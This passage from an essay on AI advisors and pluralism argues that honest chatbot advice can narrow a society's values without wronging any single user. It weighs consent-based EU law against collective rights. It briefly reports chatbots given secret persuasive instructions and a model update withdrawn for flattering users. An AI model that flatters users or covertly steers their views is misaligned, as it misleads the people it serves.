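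The argument is even more persuasive for values, because people may owe others some of their money but hardly owe them their convictions. If everyone changed their mind through honest conversation, the new range of views is as legitimate as the old one. Preserving the old range by force would mean preventing people from changing their minds or withholding good advice from them. A woman who is miserable at her father's bedside should not have to stay there so that others can learn from her example.

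This is a strong reason to think that the users wronged nobody, but people can lose something without being wronged. If all the young people in a village freely move to the city, each move is just, but the village still dies. The people in Nozick's example who stay at home keep their money, whereas people who never use the advisor lose some of the variety around them. Nozick could answer that this variety never belonged to them. That may be right, but the remaining villagers never owned their young neighbours either, and they are worse off without them.

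### Agreement as a good thing

Some agreement is better than the disagreement it replaces. In *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams argues that social media moved influence from experts to ordinary people, and that language models will partly reverse this. He calls the models "a technocratising force", as quoted in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*. Williams expects companies to make their chatbots accurate because they want to sell expert-level help, and false or partisan answers would damage their reputations. According to Hvylya's *Philosopher explained how LLMs could undo the damage*, he builds on the journalist Dylan Matthews's idea that chatbots make people's views of reality converge, whereas social media made them diverge.

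If people can't agree whether a vaccine works, they can hardly decide together what to do about it. A shared advisor that gives everyone the same accurate account of the evidence would therefore be a public good too. It might even help pluralism, because people who agree on the facts can see more clearly where their values differ.

The evidence supports Williams most where experts agree. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared the answers of 15 models with 45,983 answers that leading economists gave on 885 propositions. The models usually took the same side as the consensus but did worse where the economists were divided. There is no body of experts on family duty whose consensus a model could follow.

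Some people would also lose more than others if views converged on expert opinion. Williams (2025) argued in *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy* that social media gave a voice to conservative and populist views that were widespread but that elites had marginalized. If chatbots shift influence back to elites, people who hold those views may lose some of that voice. This may be a loss when the view is that grown children belong near their parents, but not when it is a mistake about vaccines.

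Schools, print and broadcasting also made people more alike, and few people want to undo that. Mill complained that people in his day read and heard the same things, and he blamed education and better communications, among other causes. French schools taught French to children from Breton-speaking homes and sometimes punished them for speaking Breton. The punishment was a wrong in itself, but a common language let people work and argue with others across the country.

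More people once heard the same few voices on television than now ask chatbots for personal advice. In *Pro-social media*, Matthews cites research from the mid-1960s that found that 90% of American televisions in use at the dinner hour were tuned to one of three network newscasts. With so few competitors, the networks had little to gain from being different and became very similar. By the mid-1970s their share had fallen to 75%, and cable channels later divided the audience further. So convergence can reverse when technology changes, although a language or a congregation that has died out is harder to bring back.

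The closest precedent may be the newspaper advice column. In the twentieth century, the twin sisters who wrote as Ann Landers and Dear Abby advised tens of millions of American readers on marriage, manners and ageing parents. Readers of a column all saw the same answer, and anyone who disagreed could write in. A chatbot answers in private, so a million people could get the same advice without knowing that others had received it, and nobody would think to challenge it in public.

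Some values deserve to disappear. The belief that a daughter must obey her father in choosing a husband has harmed many women, and a society that loses it becomes better, though less varied. Nobody should want a wide range of opinion on slavery. Pluralists therefore cannot treat every decline in diversity as a loss, and must say which differences are worth keeping.

But in the averaging formula, the advisor pulls cruel and admirable minorities equally towards the middle. In the early eighteenth century, the few Quakers who condemned slavery held an extreme view, and an advisor that reflected average opinion would have told them to moderate it. An advisor with better reasons than its users could have moved people towards the Quakers instead. The objection is therefore strongest if the advisor is wiser than the public, which we can't assume just because each user is pleased with the advice.

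### Agreement through a single source

One reply to the case for convergence is that when people agree because they copied a single source, their agreement is only as reliable as that source. In the example of the siblings, if all five judge separately and agree, they are right about 99% of the time. If they agree because they all copied the advisor, they are right 80% of the time, as often as the advisor is.

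However, people have rarely reached moral agreement independently. Opponents of slavery and child labour spread their views through sermons, pamphlets and petitions, often copying one another. If independence meant freedom from influence, the agreement that children should not work in mines would not be independent either.

A weaker test is whether people would still agree on the same view if one source had taken the opposite side. The agreement about child labour would probably have survived the loss of any one newspaper. In the running case, people would converge on a different view if the advisor's view changed. Under the earlier assumptions, three conversations with an advisor at 8 would raise the average view of family duty from 5 to 6.5, and three with an advisor at 2 would lower it to 3.5. Real people are less passive than the formula implies, but the people Landes and colleagues studied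 tended to defer to advice that wasn't absurd, so they might have accepted either answer.

A national curriculum set by one ministry can fail the same test, so this distinction does not separate AI from everything that came before it. It also does not show that people are worse off when the single source happens to be right. They lose a safeguard, which matters if the source is wrong or if circumstances change and its advice no longer suits them.

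The distinction also leaves much of Williams's case intact. When doctors have tested a vaccine independently and reached the same conclusion, a chatbot that repeats their conclusion is a single source that draws on many. Advice about family duty has no comparable tests behind it. And if doctors begin to consult the same chatbot before they reach their own conclusions, it may repeat a consensus that it helped to create.

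## Why protections based on individual consent miss this harm

Most laws against unwanted influence depend on the person influenced. They require her permission, give her information, or let her leave or complain. In the running case she is content, and almost all of any loss from her society's values becoming more alike falls on people who took no part in her conversation.

### Whose claims a person can waive

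A tenant can let a friend practise the drums in her flat at midnight. Because she agreed, he does not wrong her, but her neighbours still have a claim to a night's sleep. Similarly, a daughter who asks the advisor about her mother accepts its influence on herself. In the earlier example, her conversation did 20 units of harm to the society. She bore 0.00002 of that, and nobody authorised her to accept the rest for other people.

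One answer is to give everyone else a claim too, as the law does for the tenant's neighbours. But if each person could enforce or waive that claim as she liked, any one of a million people could veto any conversation. Even if each had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that they would all agree is about 1 in 22,000.

Vetoes would also block conversations that do more good than harm. The woman with nobody else to turn to gained 30 units from a conversation that did the society 20 units of harm. She could in theory compensate everyone and still be 10 units better off, but any one of the million people could refuse until she offered that person nearly all of the 10. If people could claim compensation but not veto conversations, each would be entitled to 0.00002 units per conversation, which is far too little to be worth the trouble of claiming.

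A veto would also give each person power over other people's minds. A man who wanted his neighbours to stay devout could stop them from asking for advice. The same reasoning would let him object to novels, sermons and long talks with a sister, which also change what people value. So if people have an interest in a varied society, giving each person a right to approve everyone else's advisor is the wrong way to protect that interest.

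### Six protections applied to the running case

The table lists six existing protections, with a change to the running case that could bring each one into play.

| Protection | When it applies | Change that could trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | Someone acts on a person without her free and informed permission | The company secretly runs psychological experiments on its users |
| Disclosure that one is talking to an AI | A person might mistake an AI for a human | The company presents the advisor as a human counsellor |
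| Opting out or switching provider | A person wants to stop using a service | A contract ties her to the advisor for ten years |
| Data-protection rights | An organization handles information about an identifiable person | The company sells her mother's diagnosis to an insurer |
| The EU's ban on manipulative AI | An AI system manipulates or deceives people and causes significant harm | The advisor invents a shortage of care homes, and she gives up her job and savings |
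| Freedom of thought and mental integrity | Someone forces, punishes or tampers with a person's thinking | A government makes people consult the advisor until they give the approved answer |

Each change would give a particular person a complaint even if the million people's values stayed as varied as before.

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has required disclosure since 2 August 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI*, a law firm's summary. The EU postponed some of the Act's other duties in July, but the delay does not extend to providers of systems that interact directly with people, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by a Slovenian regulator. But users in the running case already know that the advisor is an AI, and people who never use it hear its views from a brother or a colleague,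 who has no duty to say where he got them.

A person who opts out escapes the advisor's direct influence but regains almost none of the lost variety. In the earlier example, a user who left would lose the 10 units she gained from the advice and recover only 0.00002. Switching to another provider makes little difference if the new advisor gives much the same answers.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, lets people see, correct and erase the information that organizations hold about them. Erasing a conversation deletes the record, but the user keeps the view she formed. The GDPR also gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone, but this doesn't cover the daughter's choice about the job because she makes it herself. Her mother may have a claim about the diagnosis that her daughter typed in. Nobody has a claim about the spread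 of values, because it is a fact about the population rather than information about an identifiable person.

### The ban on manipulative AI

Of the six protections, the ban on manipulation comes closest to the running case. Sweden's National Board of Trade writes in *Collective Societal Risks* (2026) that Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits "manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort behaviour and cause harm". The ban in Article 5(1)(a) applies only if the technique also impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and the harm is significant.

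The ban in the 2021 draft of the Act, which Smuha examined, required "physical or psychological harm", which left out harm to society. The final version refers to significant harm and includes harm to groups and to people other than the user, so a lawyer might argue that a large loss of pluralism counts. But the advisor in the running case doesn't manipulate or deceive anyone, so the ban does not apply, however large the loss.

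The recent amendments left this part of the law in place. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, the July 2026 regulation withdrew nothing already in force and increased the number of prohibited practices from eight to ten. The new bans do not affect advice. Radel-Cormann (2026) explains in *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* that they concern systems that generate or manipulate certain realistic images and videos, and that they take effect on 2 December 2026.

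Article 5(1)(b) also prohibits systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, such as age, disability or poverty. Some people ask a chatbot for guidance because they can't afford a professional, which makes them vulnerable. But giving them the good advice they asked for doesn't exploit them.

A harder case would be a commercial chatbot with secret instructions like those in the experiment by Teng and colleagues, which moved people's moral ratings towards the middle. Users would not know that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, so a regulator could plausibly call the technique deceptive. The regulator would still have to show significant harm, and the highest ratings in the experiment fell only from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale. If it looked at one user at a time, it might find nothing serious enough to prohibit.

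Smuha also criticized the draft for giving citizens no right to complain to a regulator. The final Act lets anyone report a suspected infringement, even if they suffered no harm. That would help if a company had broken a rule and nobody affected wanted to act. The neighbours in the running case could complain, but they would have no infringement to report.

### Rights over one's own mind

Freedom of thought protects a person's beliefs from force and punishment, and the right to mental integrity protects her mind from interference. It is unsettled how far these rights apply to a company whose product influences its users. But in the running case, the users asked for the influence and could have ignored it.

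Their neighbours could not rely on freedom of thought either, because it gives them no say over what other people think. If the neighbours demanded that the users keep their old convictions for the sake of variety, the users could cite freedom of thought as a reason to refuse.

Smuha gives a broader reason why human rights are poorly suited to addressing this kind of harm. Many human rights concern harm to an individual, so a harm to society may not correspond to any one right. The harm may instead be to the social conditions that people need to exercise their rights at all. For example, the right to choose one's religion is worth less to a girl who has only ever met people of one faith, even though nobody has violated that right.

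Smuha also mentions a case in which human rights helped with a problem that affected a whole society. In the 2019 Urgenda case, the Dutch supreme court relied on human rights when it ordered the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions. But she adds that courts usually still require proof of individual harm. A resident who fears climate change can point to floods and deadly heatwaves, whereas someone who sued over a loss of pluralism might have only slightly less varied views among the people she meets as evidence of harm to herself.

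### Smuha's three obstacles

Even people who have a right often fail to enforce it. Smuha gives three reasons, which she calls the knowledge gap, threshold and egocentrism problems.

The knowledge gap problem is that people may not know that an AI system has harmed them, or may be unable to prove it. A traveller stopped by police because of a faulty facial recognition system may never learn why. More openness about the system would often help in Smuha's examples, but in the running case a user could read all of the advisor's code and her whole conversation without finding the harm. To detect a 5% fall in the spread of values, someone would have to survey thousands of people before and after they used the advisor.

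Someone who complained of this harm would also struggle to show who caused it. Smuha describes a "many hands" problem, in which so many people and organizations contribute to an outcome that nobody can tell which of them made the difference. One firm may have trained the model, another may have built the app, and the user's friends may have passed on its advice. Migration, television and new generations would also have changed the mix of values in society.

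The threshold problem is that a person's own loss may be too small to justify the cost of a challenge. Suppose a lawsuit would cost 500 units and restore all the variety that a million people lost, which is worth 20 units to each of them. Society would recover 20 million units, but nobody would have a personal reason to sue, because whoever sued would pay 500 units to recover 20.

A class action, in which many people sue together and share the cost, can overcome this problem when each person has a small claim. If a bank overcharges a million customers by 20 euros each, their lawyers can add up the claims. In the running case, the company wronged nobody, so there would be no claims to add up.

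The egocentrism problem is that people agree to a practice because they gain from it, and may not know or care what it does to others. Smuha notes that their agreement can also undermine a case someone else wants to bring for them. If a consumer group sued the advisor's developer on the daughter's behalf, the developer could answer that she knew what she was using and was grateful for it.

"Egocentrism" is too harsh a word for the daughter, who may be thinking mostly about her mother. A user can also care deeply about pluralism and still ask for advice, because going without it herself would preserve very little pluralism.

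Smuha developed these three ideas for cases in which an AI system infringes an individual right, such as the right to equal treatment, and also damages society. In those cases, removing the obstacles would help society because someone would enforce the right. In the running case, removing them would change nothing, because even a user who had perfect evidence and a free lawyer, and who had changed her mind about consenting, would have no infringement to take to court.

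### The gap in European law

In April 2026, the National Board of Trade, Sweden's trade agency, reached a similar conclusion about EU law as a whole. Drawing on Smuha, it found that the EU's rules mainly concern technical risks, illegal content and identifiable harm to individuals, and largely leave out effects that build up as millions of people repeatedly use lawful systems. The agency argued that a million recommendations pushing people in the same direction might do harm even though a single one does not.

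It found similar limits in laws written for other purposes. Product safety law can cover psychological harm such as anxiety or poor sleep, but only if the harm is concrete, immediate and traceable to the product. The law on unfair commercial practices concerns what people buy, and a separate set of rules covers only political advertising. These laws may not cover a son who has come to see his duty to his father as one consideration among several, since he may have no anxiety or trouble sleeping, and he has bought nothing and seen no political advertisement.

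The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess risks to society, but the analysis found this duty too vague to enforce easily against effects that build up from lawful use. No authority has a clear mandate to deal with such effects either. One set of regulators supervises products and another supervises platforms, but neither is responsible for long-term changes in how people think.

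The analysis is stronger on the law than on the effects of chatbots. Most of its examples come from social media feeds and online shops, which often rank content to hold people's attention. Its evidence that AI systems change behaviour includes a voting experiment with 61 million Facebook users, published in 2012. That experiment shows that a small influence can matter at very large scale, but not that balanced advice makes people's values more alike.

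The analysis briefly distinguishes chatbots from feeds. It says that language models give users "broadly similar responses", so the risk is less that people end up in separate information bubbles and more that contested or uncertain knowledge looks settled to everyone. This is close to the running case, but the analysis understates how much chatbots already adapt to individual users through memory of past conversations and flattery.

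Lawmakers may have left some of the gap on purpose, although the subtitle of the analysis calls it a "blind spot". The analysis acknowledges that rules on behavioural influence raise concerns about freedom of expression. A state that lets adults persuade one another has good reason not to regulate honest conversations merely because they succeed in persuading someone.

The National Board of Trade also compares AI with chemicals. Early European laws regulated hazardous substances one at a time, and later laws considered people's combined exposure to them. This shows that laws can be adapted to address cumulative harm. But there is no accepted way to measure how much agreement about family duty is too much, whereas toxicologists can estimate how much of a chemical is dangerous.

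### The privacy precedent

Privacy lawyers have struggled for longer with choices that affect people who did not make them. Suppose a man gives an app access to his address book so it can find his friends. The app also gets the name, number and perhaps birthday of his dentist, his former wife and several hundred other people, none of whom agreed to this.

Fairfield and Engel (2015), in *Privacy as a Public Good*, used the economics of public goods to explain why such choices leave people with too little privacy. Each person gets the full benefit of sharing data but bears only part of the harm, so standard economic theory predicts that people will protect privacy too little, even if they all value it equally. The loss in the example of the million users came about in the same way.

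Fairfield and Engel were not entirely pessimistic, because people in experiments cooperate more than the theory predicts. In a typical experiment, four players receive 20 tokens each and can put any number into a shared pool. Every token in the pool gives each player 0.4 tokens, so a player who puts one in loses 0.6 while the other three gain 1.2 between them. Each player ends up with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes.

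A purely selfish player would contribute nothing, but many real players do contribute, and they contribute more when they can talk to one another or punish those who hold back. Fairfield and Engel concluded that communities can sometimes protect a public good without heavy-handed government intervention.

Group agreements are less promising for protecting the diversity of values than for protecting privacy. A family can agree not to post photographs of the children and will notice if an uncle breaks the agreement. Chatbot users ask in private, so they rarely know who else has asked or what answers those people got. Even if they did know, few people would think it right to punish a woman for seeking advice about her mother.

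Regan (2016), in *Response to Privacy as a Public Good*, called for a clearer concept of the group that is supposed to cooperate and for more attention to the platforms where groups meet. Both points matter for AI influence because a million people who consult the same advisor are hardly a community. They may have nothing else in common and no place to discuss what it told them.

Companies also have more reason to protect privacy than to protect the diversity of their users' values. Hirsch (2016), in *Privacy, Public Goods, and the Tragedy of the Trust Commons*, compared users' trust to a fishery, which recovers from moderate fishing but can collapse if everyone takes too much. Companies that together destroyed this trust would hurt their own business. The developer of an AI advisor doesn't have the same incentive to protect diversity, because its users could come to hold much more similar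 values without trusting it any less.

In *Data Governance for a Society of Equals*, the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen explains why individual control fails by distinguishing two kinds of relation that data creates. A vertical relation connects a person with the company that collects her data. Horizontal relations connect her with other people whom the data also describes or helps the company to influence.

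A woman who sends her saliva to a genetic testing company has a vertical relation with it, and her consent can make that relation fair. But her sample also reveals information about her brothers and cousins, who did not consent. Viljoen writes, "I cannot consent on behalf of another". Companies also place people in groups, such as women or cat lovers, and use what they learn from some members to influence the rest.

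In *The Data Economy is Political*, Waldman (2021) reviewed a longer article by Viljoen and agreed that giving individuals more control over their data does not adequately address harms of this kind. Most proposals for privacy laws at the time still relied on individual rights to such control and on companies' own compliance procedures.

The running case has the same structure. The user has a vertical relation with the advisor, and nothing is wrong with it. But she also has horizontal relations with neighbours, children and people who share her faith, and her consent does not settle what she owes them.

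But the precedent supports only part of the argument. The woman's brother can complain that a company has learned something about him in particular. In the running case, no one passes on information about the neighbours, and the influence reaches them through ordinary conversation. An advisor that stored no data could narrow a society's values just as much, so even a data law that fully accounted for horizontal relations would not necessarily prevent that narrowing.

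Viljoen also uses a different test for harmful data practices, asking whether they create or strengthen unequal relations such as exploitation and domination. She thinks some data collection is justified, or even required, because it makes people more equal. A shared advisor that gave poor families advice as good as rich families get might do well on this test while still making both groups think more alike.

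### Whether better information would help

One reply is that users would choose differently if they knew how their choices affect others. The company could tell them before each conversation that heavy use of one advisor may reduce the variety of values around them. Consent would then be better informed, and users who care about pluralism could act on that information.

Few probably would, judging by the numbers in the running example. Suppose users are accurately warned that each conversation does the society 20 units of harm in total. A user who thinks only of herself still gains almost 10 by asking. To decide against it, she would have to give a stranger's loss more than half the weight she gives her own. Hardly anyone cares that much about a million strangers, even though many people care that much about their friends.

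Telling users that everyone gets roughly the same answer might also lead them to rely on the advisor less. In the averaging formula, halving the weight from 0.2 to 0.1 would leave the spread at 1.8 instead of 1.6. But this depends on people discounting advice after a warning. In the *Science Advances* experiments mentioned earlier, people's attitudes moved towards a biased AI's position even when they had been warned.

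Describing other views would do more than a warning. For example, the advisor could explain how a devout family, a feminist philosopher and a migrant worker might each see the daughter's decision. This would give her more to think about and might lead different users to different conclusions. But it works by changing the advice itself, and a user who prefers a direct answer could still ask for one.

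Good information about the whole population would matter most to citizens and lawmakers. It could close the knowledge gap Smuha describes by showing whether the range of values is narrowing, how fast and for whom. People who learned this could support a common rule even if none of them would give up the AI advisor on their own, much as drivers can vote for cleaner air and still drive.

### Whether competition would help

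Another reply is that the market will supply variety if people want it. Someone who finds a popular chatbot too individualistic could choose one that takes family duty more seriously. Competition would help users unhappy with price, accuracy or tone, but whether it would preserve variety depends on how different the competing chatbots become.

In the earlier example, two advisors with answers at 3 and 7 on the family duty scale kept the spread at 1.93, close to the original 2. But the advisors may not stay that far apart. Suppose people consult whichever advisor is closer to their own view, so that each advisor's firm has half the market. If the firm at 3 moves to 5, it becomes the closer choice for everyone below 6, which is 69% of the population. The other firm then has to move to the middle too, and the spread falls to 1.6, as it would with a single advisor.

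The pull towards the middle is weaker when there are more firms. If three advisors all give the same moderate answer, each gets a third of the market, but one that moves slightly to the side gets almost half. Small markets can also be profitable. In a country of 60 million, the 2.3% who start above 9 would be about 1.4 million people, enough to support an advisor of their own. If that advisor's answer corresponded to 9, someone who began at 9.5 would move only to 9.4.

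Such an advisor would mainly serve people who already know they hold an unusual view and want to keep it. Someone who has never thought much about family duty has no reason to look for a specialist, so she will probably ask the general-purpose chatbot she already uses. The firm also can't charge everyone who benefits. A neighbour may be glad that a family nearby lives by a strict duty to its grandparents, but she won't pay for its subscription. The market would therefore tend to supply fewer unusual advisors than people would want if they counted the benefits to others.

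In *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) consider the related argument that developers have a commercial reason to make models more varied. Developers want models that can make scientific discoveries, and a model that always produces the same idea is bad at this. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept the argument but expect the incentive to be weak in medicine, finance, law and everyday conversation, where people often prefer consistent, cautious answers.

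Their argument is a prediction, and the evidence so far is mixed. In tests by Wright and colleagues, most families of models gave more varied factual answers over three years, as someone who trusts competition would expect. There is no comparable series of tests for advice about how to live.

Competition could also preserve variety by rewarding chatbots that agree with their users, which few people would welcome. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that developers often judge a conversation by whether the user was satisfied, and people tend to be satisfied when a chatbot agrees with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o after users reported that it had become too flattering. An advisor that agreed with every user would not make their values less diverse, but it also would not help the daughter with the job offer find out that she was wrong.

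## What a collective right to a plural society would be

Each protection in the previous section belongs to one person, who can use it or give it up. A collective right would belong to many people together, so a user who accepted the advisor's influence on herself could not give up the right for everyone else. If the million people held such a right, a company could wrong them as a group without wronging any one of them, and their loss could count as a harm even in Feinberg's stricter sense. Such a right would be useful, but to show that it exists, we need to know how a group can hold a right and what this one would require people to do.

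### How a group can hold a right

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights*, a group right belongs to a group as a group and not to its members individually. A nation's right to govern itself is the usual example. A student's right to use her university's library is not a group right, because she holds it as an individual, even though she has it only because she is a member of the university.

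Philosophers disagree about what it takes to hold a right. On the *choice theory*, a right gives its holder control over somebody else's duty, so only someone who can make choices can have one. On the *interest theory*, a right protects an interest. In Joseph Raz's version, a person has a right if some aspect of her well-being is a sufficient reason to hold others to a duty. A football club makes decisions, so it could hold rights on either theory. The population of a country, considered apart from its government, has interests but makes no decisions, so it could hold a right only on the interest theory.

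Philosophers also disagree about who holds a group right. On the *corporate* view, the group itself holds the right, as a moral entity much like a person. On the *joint* view, the members hold the right together, and the group doesn't have to exist as a separate entity. The term "collective right" covers both here, though some philosophers use it for only one.

Seymour (2025), in *Individual and Collective Rights*, defends the corporate view for peoples and criticizes Raz and others for treating moral individualism as beyond question. The legal philosopher Miodrag Jovanović holds that groups such as nations and religious communities can have value beyond what they contribute to their members' lives. In a review of Jovanović's work, Newman (2020) replies that collective rights don't need so strong a premise, and that relying on it could make legal recognition of those rights less likely. The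 joint view is enough for the running case, since it doesn't require believing that a society has a well-being of its own.

### Raz's conditions

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz set three conditions for a collective right:

1. Some interest of human beings justifies holding somebody to a duty.
2. People have that interest because they belong to a group, it concerns a public good, and the right entitles them to this good.
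3. No single member's interest in the good would be enough to justify the duty.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a city whose traffic endangers pedestrians. One pedestrian's safety would not oblige the city to build a network of walkways, but the safety of all of them might. The pedestrians could then have a right together that none of them has alone. They are not organized, and they need nothing in common except their interest in walking safely. So the million people could also hold a right together, even though they are hardly a community.

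In the earlier example, each of the million people lost 20 units because everyone used the advisor. Suppose the company could prevent this by redesigning the advisor, but the redesign would impose a total burden of 5 million units on the company and its users. One person's loss of 20 units would not justify imposing that burden, but a million people's combined loss of 20 million units might. If we simply compared the totals, the losses of at least 250,000 people would be needed to justify a duty to redesign the advisor.

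Raz thinks the number of people involved affects whether a group has a right and how strong that right is, though he does not reduce rights to such a sum. Critics, including the legal philosopher Denise Réaume, object that rights are supposed to protect people from this kind of adding up. Their worry applies to the running case, where people with rare views have the most to lose but would count for little against everyone else if the matter were settled by counting people.

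Hartney (1991), in *Some Confusions Concerning Collective Rights*, rejects moral group rights altogether. He reasons that only the lives of individual human beings have ultimate value, so a community matters only for what it does for people, and any moral rights involved must belong to individuals.

We can accept Hartney's premise without accepting the conclusion. Only individual pedestrians benefit from the walkways, but if each had a separate right to them, the city would have to build them even if only one pedestrian were left. A right can therefore rest entirely on the interests of individuals even though no individual holds it alone. Newman and the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit all accept a premise like Hartney's and still defend group rights.

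Preda (2013), in *Group rights and shared interests*, objects to the joint view. She argues that interests people merely share support rights they hold separately, and that a right that people hold only together requires a group distinct from its members. If she is right, we would have to choose between the more demanding corporate view and a million separate claims, which would bring back the problem of a million vetoes.

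### Goods that people can enjoy only together

Some goods are collective in a stronger sense than walkways. In a 1987 essay, *Can communal goods be human rights?*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron noted that people had begun to claim human rights to things like peace, economic development and a good environment. One of his examples of a communal good is the conviviality of a party. He argued that conviviality has worth for the guests together, so its worth to one guest alone cannot justify giving her an individual right to it.

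Marmor (2001) disagreed in *Do We Have a Right to Common Goods?*. A party is convivial, but its conviviality is good for the guests rather than the party. A guest may benefit greatly from something she could never enjoy alone.

Réaume called goods of this kind *participatory goods*, meaning goods that a person can enjoy only if others enjoy them too. Examples are team games, friendship and a shared language. Clean air does not qualify, because each person would benefit from breathing it even if nobody else did. According to Goemans's summary in *Group Rights, Participatory Goods, and Language Policy*, Réaume argues that no individual's interest is weighty enough to support a right to the core of such a good, so only the group could have that right.

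Pluralism is like clean air in one way and a team game in another. A girl who grows up near a Sabbath-keeping family and a couple who left their careers to grow vegetables can learn from both even if nobody else on the street is interested, just as she can enjoy clean air on her own. But for the family, keeping the Sabbath is a participatory good, like a team game, because it involves shared meals, services and neighbours who also stop work. A right to live among different ways of life would therefore protect something different from a right to keep one of them going.

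Marmor's own objection to such rights is moral. A culture exists only while enough people value it, so a right to the culture itself would give others a duty to value it. A factory owner can meet a duty to stop polluting whatever he believes, but people can preserve the view that a parent comes first only by holding it. Marmor thinks a liberal society should not impose duties to hold particular values, because people's choice of values is central to who they are.

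He accepts two narrower kinds of claim, neither of which requires anyone to believe anything. A minority may have a right to the material conditions that allow its culture to flourish, such as a fair share of public resources. People may also have a right to a fair share of a common good that already exists. For example, he argues that nobody has a right to the existence of political power, but that once it exists, people may have a right to an equal share of it.

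### Protection from outsiders and power over members

The philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguishes two kinds of claims a group can make. *External protections* limit what the larger society may do to the group, while *internal restrictions* limit what the group's own members may do. Kymlicka supports many external protections for minorities but is reluctant to allow internal restrictions. In *The Subject of Minority Rights*, Palma sees the distinction as an attempt to reconcile liberals, who put individual freedom first, with communitarians, who stress people's ties to their communities.

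Kymlicka (1998), in *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice*, describes a problem that resembles the running case. Governments have often encouraged people to settle in a minority's homeland. Each settler exercises a right to move freely within the country, and the minority's members keep their votes and their freedom of speech. But once enough settlers arrive, they outnumber the minority in its own territory. Ethnic Russians defended their settlement in the Baltic republics as an exercise of their human right to move within the Soviet Union. Minorities have responded by asking for reserved land, long residence requirements for voting in local elections, or public schools that teach only in the local language.

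In both cases, many permissible acts add up to a loss for a group without violating any individual's rights. But the governments Kymlicka describes often used settlement to weaken the minority, and the settlers came from outside. In the running case, nobody is trying to weaken the people who put a parent first, and their numbers fall because some of them change their minds.

That makes the line between protection and restriction harder to draw. A rule that stops the company from giving everyone the same answer is an external protection. But forbidding a member of a strict congregation to ask the advisor is an internal restriction, even if the congregation describes it as protection from an outside company.

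### What existing law recognizes

After the Second World War, the United Nations replaced an earlier system that protected particular minorities with human rights for every individual. As Kymlicka recounts, the UN deleted all references to ethnic and national minorities from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Later treaties brought back some group and shared claims.

| Provision | What it protects | Who may invoke it |
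|---|---|---|
| Article 1 of both UN human rights covenants of 1966 ("common Article 1") | A people's choice of its political status and development, and its control of its natural resources | Peoples, but individuals cannot bring a complaint based on it to the UN Human Rights Committee |
| Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Minority members' freedom to enjoy their culture, practise their religion and use their language together | Individual members, who can complain to the Committee if their state accepts the procedure |
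| Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights | Everyone's right to take part in cultural life | Individuals and groups of individuals, if their state accepts the complaints procedure |
| UNESCO's 2005 Convention on the diversity of cultural expressions | States' right to support varied cultural expressions, such as films, books and music | States, in their dealings with one another |
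| Article 22 of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights | A people's economic, social and cultural development | Peoples, including through organizations that complain to the African Commission for them |

The rights in Article 27 belong to individuals, who exercise them with others. In 1990, the Human Rights Committee declined to decide whether Canada had denied self-determination to the Lubicon Lake Band, an indigenous community, but it found that Canada had violated the Article 27 rights of the band's members. In the running case, neither the state nor the company stops anyone from practising a religion or caring for a parent, so a complaint under Article 27 would probably fail.

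People don't have to belong to a minority to hold the right in Article 15. But the right protects a person's own part in cultural life, such as going to a festival or publishing a poem, and doesn't entitle her to neighbours with varied values.

The UNESCO Convention comes closest to pluralism in its purpose. A government could cite it to defend subsidies for a chatbot that offered Breton stories and songs. But the convention concerns what people create more than what they believe, and citizens cannot bring their own complaints under it.

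The clearest example of a group winning a claim as a group is the Endorois case, brought under Article 22. The Endorois, a community of about 60,000 people, herded cattle and held religious ceremonies around Lake Bogoria in Kenya. The government made the land a game reserve in 1973 and later evicted them. According to the community's complaint, officials promised fertile plots for 400 families and a quarter of the tourism income, but only 170 families received any money, in 1986.

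The complaint also states that Kenya's High Court said it could not address a community's collective right to property. Two organizations then took the case to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which decided it in 2009 under the title *Centre for Minority Rights Development (Kenya) and Minority Rights Group International*. The organizations claimed violations against both the Endorois as a people and all the individuals affected.

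The Commission found that Kenya had violated Article 22 and several other articles. It held that the right to development covers both the process and the result, and that a state violates it by failing on either. Kenya argued that elected councillors represented the community. The Commission answered that officials had presented the reserve as already settled and given the Endorois no chance to shape it. The state needed the free, prior and informed consent of the Endorois, according to their own customs, for any project with a major impact on their territory.

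The Commission recommended that Kenya return the land, pay compensation and share the income from the reserve. The government had refused to register the Endorois Welfare Committee, the community's representative body, and the Commission told it to do so. Claridge reports in *Landmark ruling provides major victory to Kenya's indigenous Endorois* that the African Union adopted the decision in February 2010.

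The decision shows that a legal body can recognize a claim that belongs to a people. But the Endorois had lost homes, pasture and cattle, so individual members also had serious complaints. None of these provisions obviously applies when a society's values become more alike and no individual has a complaint.

### Three candidate rights

A right to a plural society could mean at least three things. The table gives a version of each that imposes no duty to hold particular values.

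| | A varied environment of values | A share in deciding how shared advisors are set up | Communities' ability to sustain their ways of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | Everyone living in the society, jointly | Everyone living in the society, jointly, with an equal part for each adult | Each community that shares a way of life |
| Content | No company avoidably and substantially narrows the range of values through a shared advisor | People have a real say in the advisor's default approach to questions about how to live | The community has fair conditions for practising its way of life and passing it on |
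| Duty-bearer | The company, with the state supervising it | The company and the state | The state and the company, but not the community's own members |
| Who may waive it | The society, by a democratic decision that it can later reverse | Each adult may abstain, and the public may delegate decisions for a limited time | The community, through representatives its members accept |
| Breach in the running case | The company keeps giving everyone the same answer although it has an equally good alternative that narrows values less | The company decides alone how the advisor will weigh duty against career | The company bars a congregation from adapting the advisor to its own tradition |

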